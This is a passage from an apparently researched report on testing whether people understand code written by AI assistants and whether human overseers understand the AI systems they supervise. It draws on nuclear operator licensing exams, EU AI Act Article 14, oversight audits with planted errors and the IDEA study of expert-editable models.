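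Memory seems to account for the advantage of self-written code. Of the four mutations in each program, participants found about 2.1 in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 1.1 in the generated code. They found about 1.4 more in their own code and 2.1 more in the generated code in some other way. This doesn't show that they understood both programs equally well, because they might have found some of the mutations they caught from memory by reasoning if they had needed to. But remembering the original code helps programmers find only later changes to it, not the mistakes they made when they first wrote it, which are the ones they usually have to fix.

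Finding a fault is also different from making a change. A participant who remembers that a line contained "≥" can see that ">" is wrong without knowing what the error would do. Someone adding a feature has to decide where the new code belongs and what else must change. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that producing code and finding errors in it may require different kinds of understanding, though they expect the two to be related.

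### Choosing a test for the person

A teacher could use each of these tests on the student whose assistant wrote the smallest-number program. They could switch the assistant off and ask for another change, such as making the program return the position of the smallest number. They could ask the student to predict what the program would return for the list 3, 8, 5 if the variable "best" started at 0 (the answer is 0). Or the teacher could plant a fault by changing "less than" back to "greater than" and ask the student to find it.

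A change made without the assistant is the most direct evidence that the student can change code alone. Results with the assistant are a poor substitute. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had used AI on logic puzzles later did worse alone than their earlier results suggested. But it is hard to make sure that people work alone. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and in another about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers eventually switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

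Having people change code without help can also test the wrong thing. In a later pilot, only 60% of the people without AI finished both tasks, partly because they had trouble with Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. Balepur and colleagues' chatbot is a similar compromise, since it could remind students how to write something without writing it for them. Such help might have let more of the understanding-gated students finish.

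Prediction questions avoid this problem because the student doesn't have to write any code. They are quick to mark and can focus on the part the assistant wrote. But an assistant can answer them too, so they need the same supervision. A question that includes all the relevant code may also test only general programming knowledge. Qiao and colleagues suggest short oral exams in which students explain a function, identify possible side effects or respond to a hypothetical new requirement. Unlike a multiple-choice quiz, an oral exam lets the examiner follow up on a vague answer.

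A clear advantage of planted faults is that the tester can give the same person the same task on code they have never seen. Oertel and colleagues' participants found two-thirds of the mutations in unfamiliar code, so finding two-thirds in one's own program would not be evidence of knowing it particularly well. The other tests could use this comparison too. The main weakness of planted faults is that people can recognize them from memory. Waiting a few weeks before testing would reduce this effect, but all five experiments on programmers tested people in the same session.

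For most purposes, the best test is probably to have programmers change the code without the AI assistant, but with documentation and help with syntax, and then answer a few prediction questions. A programmer who fails to make the change but answers the questions well may only be short of practice, while one who does badly on both probably doesn't understand the program.

### When the pair's performance is enough

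The programmer's own understanding may not matter as long as the programmer and the assistant produce good software together. Employers rarely test accountants without a spreadsheet or care which part of a code change came from a person. On an ability-based account of understanding, a pair that reliably makes correct changes can be said to understand the program, even if neither could make them alone. Balepur and colleagues accept that productivity may be enough for projects such as a personal website made for fun. The students in their study preferred the agent, even though those who used it recognized that they understood their code less well.

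This reply becomes more convincing as AI improves. Four of the five studies used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-32B. Current assistants are far more capable, so a programmer and an assistant working together today should pass more tests and get stuck less often. But their success shows less about the programmer when the assistant can do more of the work alone.

Sometimes the person has to work without the assistant. Balepur and colleagues give outages and confidential work as examples. More often, the assistant is available but can't solve the problem. Six of Oertel and colleagues' participants described getting stuck in a loop where they gave the model an error message, received new code, and found that it didn't work either. At that point, someone has to understand the program well enough to take over.

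A programmer and an AI assistant can also fail without noticing. When Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench, about one in five patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. A person who reads the code might catch such errors, but ten of Oertel and colleagues' participants had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for "my future self".

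A programmer and an assistant may also work together only briefly. If the programmer moves to another team or the company switches to a different model, the old pair's success is weak evidence of how the new pair will do. Whoever takes over the program will want to ask somebody how it works, which is why Storey treats cognitive debt as a problem for teams.

Finally, testers sometimes need to know the person's own ability, as in a course, a job interview or a decision about who should supervise an AI system. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who already knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot, but not with the agent. Nearly everyone who had the agent did well, so marks for the finished game would have hidden the difference between strong and weak students. The questions about the code revealed that difference in both groups.

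## Testing whether human overseers understand the system they supervise

An overseer is a person responsible for supervising a system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Nuclear reactor operators do this job. In the United States they need a licence, which requires passing a written examination, a walk-through of individual tasks and a simulator test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the rules, and its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* explains how examiners test applicants and why.

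### Three questions about a pump

The written part is entirely multiple choice, and the pass mark is 80%. The NRC gives three questions about cavitation as examples of the kind it wants. Cavitation happens when vapour bubbles form in a pump and collapse as they reach higher pressure. In the first question, the applicant picks the correct description of cavitation from four, and in the second, the applicant picks something that could cause it in a running pump. The correct choice is to partly close the valve on the pump's inlet, which lowers the pressure there. In the third, an operator hears a noise like marbles rattling inside a pump and sees its discharge pressure fluctuate, and the applicant has to identify the problem.

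The question about the description is a weak test of explanation, because the applicant only has to recognize a definition. The NRC prefers questions about causes and diagnosis, which are closer to what operators do. But an applicant who has learned that cavitation sounds like marbles could also answer the diagnosis question from memory. The NRC limits how many questions examiners may reuse, because applicants who have already seen a question need only recognize the answer.

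Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer and mark, so an exam can cover many topics. This breadth matters because the job analysis behind the exam identified nearly 800 tasks and more than 28,000 pieces of knowledge and skill. Even after the NRC discarded those unrelated to safety, an exam could only sample the rest.

### Tasks that don't go to plan

In the walk-through, an examiner gives an applicant a series of tasks in the control room, a simulator or the plant. In the plant, applicants describe exactly what they would do instead of operating the equipment. Applicants can consult the usual procedures, but they can't get help. If an applicant asks the examiner to check a step, which a colleague would normally do, the examiner acknowledges the request whether or not the step is right.

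Applicants for an ordinary operator's licence do 15 tasks, and the pass mark is again 80%. In four to six of the tasks, something unexpected prevents the normal method from working, and the applicant has to notice this and finish the task another way. The NRC uses these "alternate path" tasks to assess understanding. If all 15 tasks count equally, an applicant who did every routine task correctly but failed every alternate-path task would score between 60% and 73% and fail.

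At least one alternate-path task must be new or altered, for much the same reason that Wertheimer altered his parallelograms. The tasks are less demanding than they may sound, because the plant's procedures already contain the alternative method and the applicant only has to realize that it applies.

### Malfunctions in a simulator

In the simulator test, applicants work in a crew and treat the simulator as their plant. They usually face two or three scenarios of 60 to 90 minutes each, in which examiners introduce a planned series of malfunctions. For example, examiners may start a small leak in a steam generator and keep it small to see how the crew allows for it in everything else they do. They may also have one failure cause another, which tests whether the operators know how the plant's systems affect each other. The NRC advises against relying on sudden, dramatic failures because they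 often leave operators with little to do but watch.

These scenarios are similar to a modification test. Applicants change the plant's state rather than its design, but they have to deal with the fault without causing new problems elsewhere. An error counts as significant if it leads to an avoidable activation of the reactor's protection system, even a manual one, so applicants are unlikely to earn good marks by shutting the reactor down at the first sign of trouble.

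Examiners compare what each applicant does with a list of expected actions, and the most important actions need measurable limits. The NRC's example of a badly written standard is "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi), start pump XYZ", which an operator would still meet by waiting until the pressure reached zero to start the pump. A good standard also states how low the pressure may fall before the operator must have started the pump.

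The crew's success could hide one member's ignorance, just as an AI assistant's work can hide a programmer's. The NRC therefore holds applicants responsible for any mistake they begin to make, even if a colleague corrects the mistake in time. If an applicant notices a colleague's mistake and doesn't correct it, the examiner may conclude that the applicant agreed with it.

### Does the examination predict performance?

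Applicants must pass every part, because each part tests something the others can't. The written exam covers far more topics than a few scenarios could. The walk-through shows what an applicant can do alone, while the simulator shows how they diagnose a developing problem and work with others. The NRC warns against treating the written exam as less important than the practical parts, since operators without a solid grasp of the basics may not cope with situations outside the procedures.

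The NRC bases its case for the exam's validity on the exam's content. Examiners draw questions and tasks from the job analysis, and licensed operators and NRC examiners have rated how much each item matters for safety. This is good evidence that the exam covers the job, but it doesn't show whether people who do better on the exam later run reactors better, or which part of the exam best predicts how well they do. That would be hard to study because applicants who fail never run a reactor and serious emergencies are rare.

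The pass mark also depends on judgment, because examiners try to write an exam on which a barely qualified applicant would score 80%. Historically, about 90% of applicants have reached that score. The reactor exam is a useful model for testing overseers, but the NRC's argument for it doesn't show how well it predicts performance.

### What the EU requires of people who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* web page. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to:

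- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 contains no test of whether a particular person can do these things. It mainly concerns how providers design and supply the system. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but someone can attend a course without understanding it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That may catch some errors, but both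 people can misunderstand the system in the same way.

Official guidance hasn't filled the gap yet. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help organizations decide whether a system is high-risk, but leave how to meet the requirements to later guidelines. Technical standards could specify a test, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites this delay as one reason for the changes. It also weakened a more general duty. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

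According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, they apply from 2 August 2028.

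### Checklists and planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways auditors could check human oversight. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that the overseer has had adequate training and a warning about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is easy to do, but an overseer who understood nothing could satisfy every item. Auditors could instead have overseers supervise the system for a set time and measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that need overriding.

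The second approach resembles the reactor scenarios, and testers could plant errors in the same way. Suppose a tester shows two overseers 200 loan decisions made by an AI system, 20 of which are wrong. Each overseer can accept or reverse each decision.

| | Wrong decisions reversed | Right decisions reversed | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | – | – | 180 of 200 |
| Overseer A | 16 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 187 of 200 |
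| Overseer B | 18 of 20 | 90 of 180 | 108 of 200 |

Overseer B catches more errors but makes the decisions much worse overall, so a tester who counted only the errors caught would choose the wrong person. Even Overseer A's result doesn't prove that A understands the AI system, because an experienced loan officer could spot most bad loan decisions without knowing anything about how the system makes them. To check for that understanding, the tester could add a prediction test that asks which kinds of applicant the system is likely to misjudge, or how its decision would change if an applicant earned less.

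Overseers may also be more alert during a test than at work. The NRC notes that operators in a simulator expect something to happen, and an overseer who knows that a tenth of the decisions are wrong will probably pay more attention than one who meets a bad decision once a month. Langer and colleagues point out that some jobs, such as monitoring autonomous vehicles, may require people to stay vigilant for long periods, which a short test with many errors would not measure.

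Tests of this kind are expensive and need people who know how to run experiments. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it isn't clear how often to repeat a test when the AI system or the staff change. For some requirements, such as fairness, testers may disagree about which outputs are wrong because definitions conflict. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. However, a checklist may give a clear result even in an organization that has trained everyone badly. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, so even a modest practical test would be an improvement.

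### Experts who corrected a model

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, gave experts a chance to correct an AI system by changing it. IDEA turns a language model's way of making a yes-or-no decision into a formula that people can read and edit. For a loan, the language model lists relevant factors, such as stable employment and a good credit history. IDEA then asks it how likely approval would be under many combinations of these factors, and fits this formula to the answers:

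P(approve) = σ(α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ)

Each f is 1 if a factor is favourable and 0 if it isn't. The weight β is the factor's own influence, γ is the extra influence of two favourable factors together, α is a starting value, and σ converts the total into a probability. The language model still reads each new application and fills in the factors, but the formula produces the probability of approval.

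An expert who thinks a factor shouldn't count can set its weights to zero, which removes its influence on the formula's result. In the study's loan example, removing credit history raises one applicant's probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. Telling language models to ignore a factor was much less reliable. When He and colleagues did this, the factor's influence fell by only 6% to 43%, depending on the model and how they questioned it.

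The researchers then took 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong, 20 from each of five data sets on subjects such as loans, share prices and common sense. Experts removed the factors they considered irrelevant and added any they thought were missing. These edits corrected 38 of the 100 errors. The researchers also gave equivalent advice in words to a language model that reasons step by step before answering, which corrected only 12.

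Both results came from equivalent advice, so the gap between 38 and 12 mostly reflects how reliably each system followed that advice and is little evidence of how well the experts understood anything. The gap may also reflect other differences between the systems, since the 100 cases were IDEA's errors and the step-by-step model might not have made the same ones.

The 38 corrections are better evidence of what the experts knew, but they need a comparison. Each decision had only two possible outcomes, so any edit that changed a wrong answer made it right, and some random edits would have done that too. He and colleagues don't report how many errors non-experts or random edits would have corrected. They also don't report whether the experts' edits made any correct decisions wrong, which could happen because a factor's weight can affect many cases.

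An edit can also correct the system's answer while leaving the underlying fault in place. In one of the study's examples, an executive dismisses a proposal without looking at the data, but a small language model records that the executive evaluated it thoroughly. The fault is in how the model read the case. Setting the weight on thorough evaluation to zero might still produce the right decision, but the system would then ignore thorough evaluations in other cases.

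The experts may have understood the 62 remaining errors but been unable to fix them, because they could only change the factors and their weights. In a separate sample of errors by the largest model, 32% came from misreading the case and 26% from the way IDEA handled missing information. An expert could recognize either fault and still have no suitable way to repair it.

Another part of the study offers somewhat better evidence of expertise. Three credit analysts listed the factors that matter for loans without seeing the language model's list. They included three factors that the model had missed, among them the applicant's existing relationship with the bank. Adding these factors improved accuracy on the loan data by 2.3 percentage points. This result covers the loan data as a whole and not just selected errors, but it shows only that the analysts understood lending, since they could have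 made the same list without seeing the AI system.

### Explanations for people who can't edit the system

Most overseers don't have a formula they can edit. Orgad and colleagues note that developers and researchers with access to a model's internals make most of the changes to it, while doctors and other users decide what to do with its output. An explanation is useful to these users if it helps them tell when to rely on the system. A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether a suggested diagnosis depends on medically relevant features, and a list of important pixels doesn't show this.

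An explanation can seem sensible to experts without helping them oversee the system. He et al. had three experts rank the factors for each decision without seeing IDEA's weights. The experts' combined ranking agreed closely with IDEA's (average correlation 0.83). This suggests that IDEA weighs the factors much as experts do. It doesn't show that seeing the weights helps experts predict IDEA's decisions or catch its mistakes.

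The experiment on judging program patches did compare people's performance with and without AI-generated explanations. The explanations usually helped, but on one bug people did worse because some accepted the AI's reasoning too readily. That failure is especially worrying for oversight, since overseers are there to catch the AI's mistakes. A test of explanations should therefore report separately how people do when the system is right and when it is wrong. If the system is right 95% of the time, an explanation that persuades people to agree with it will improve their average score while making them worse at catching errors.

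Langer and colleagues propose controlled experiments to find out which kinds of explanation best support oversight, but they expect that reliable conclusions will often need several studies. In the patch experiment, for example, the effect of an explanation depended on the bug.

### Stopping a system and repairing it

Even overseers who have permission to change an AI system usually shouldn't practise on the live one. A change that corrects one decision can damage others, as often happens when people edit facts in language models. Reactor examiners avoid this risk by putting malfunctions in a simulator. An organization could give overseers a copy of its AI system with planted faults, but it would have to update the copy whenever the real system changed. The tester also has to know which faults to plant, which is harder when nobody knows all the ways the AI system can fail.

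Overseers who can't change the system can still change its inputs. Someone who supervises a hiring system could invent an application, predict what the system would do if the applicant had a two-year employment gap, and then run both versions. This is a prediction test based on Woodward's what-if questions, and it requires no access to the system's weights. It would also show whether a system told to ignore employment gaps was doing so.

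Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override or stop a system, but not that they be able to repair it. Stopping takes much less understanding, since a person can press a button without knowing what went wrong. A rule such as "stop if anything looks odd" may be enough when stopping causes little disruption and no harm. But when a hospital or a power network depends on the system, or when halting it halfway through a task would leave things in a worse state, the overseer needs to know which problems justify stopping and what will happen afterwards. A tester can check this by including some scenarios in which the overseer should stop the system and others in which they should leave it running.
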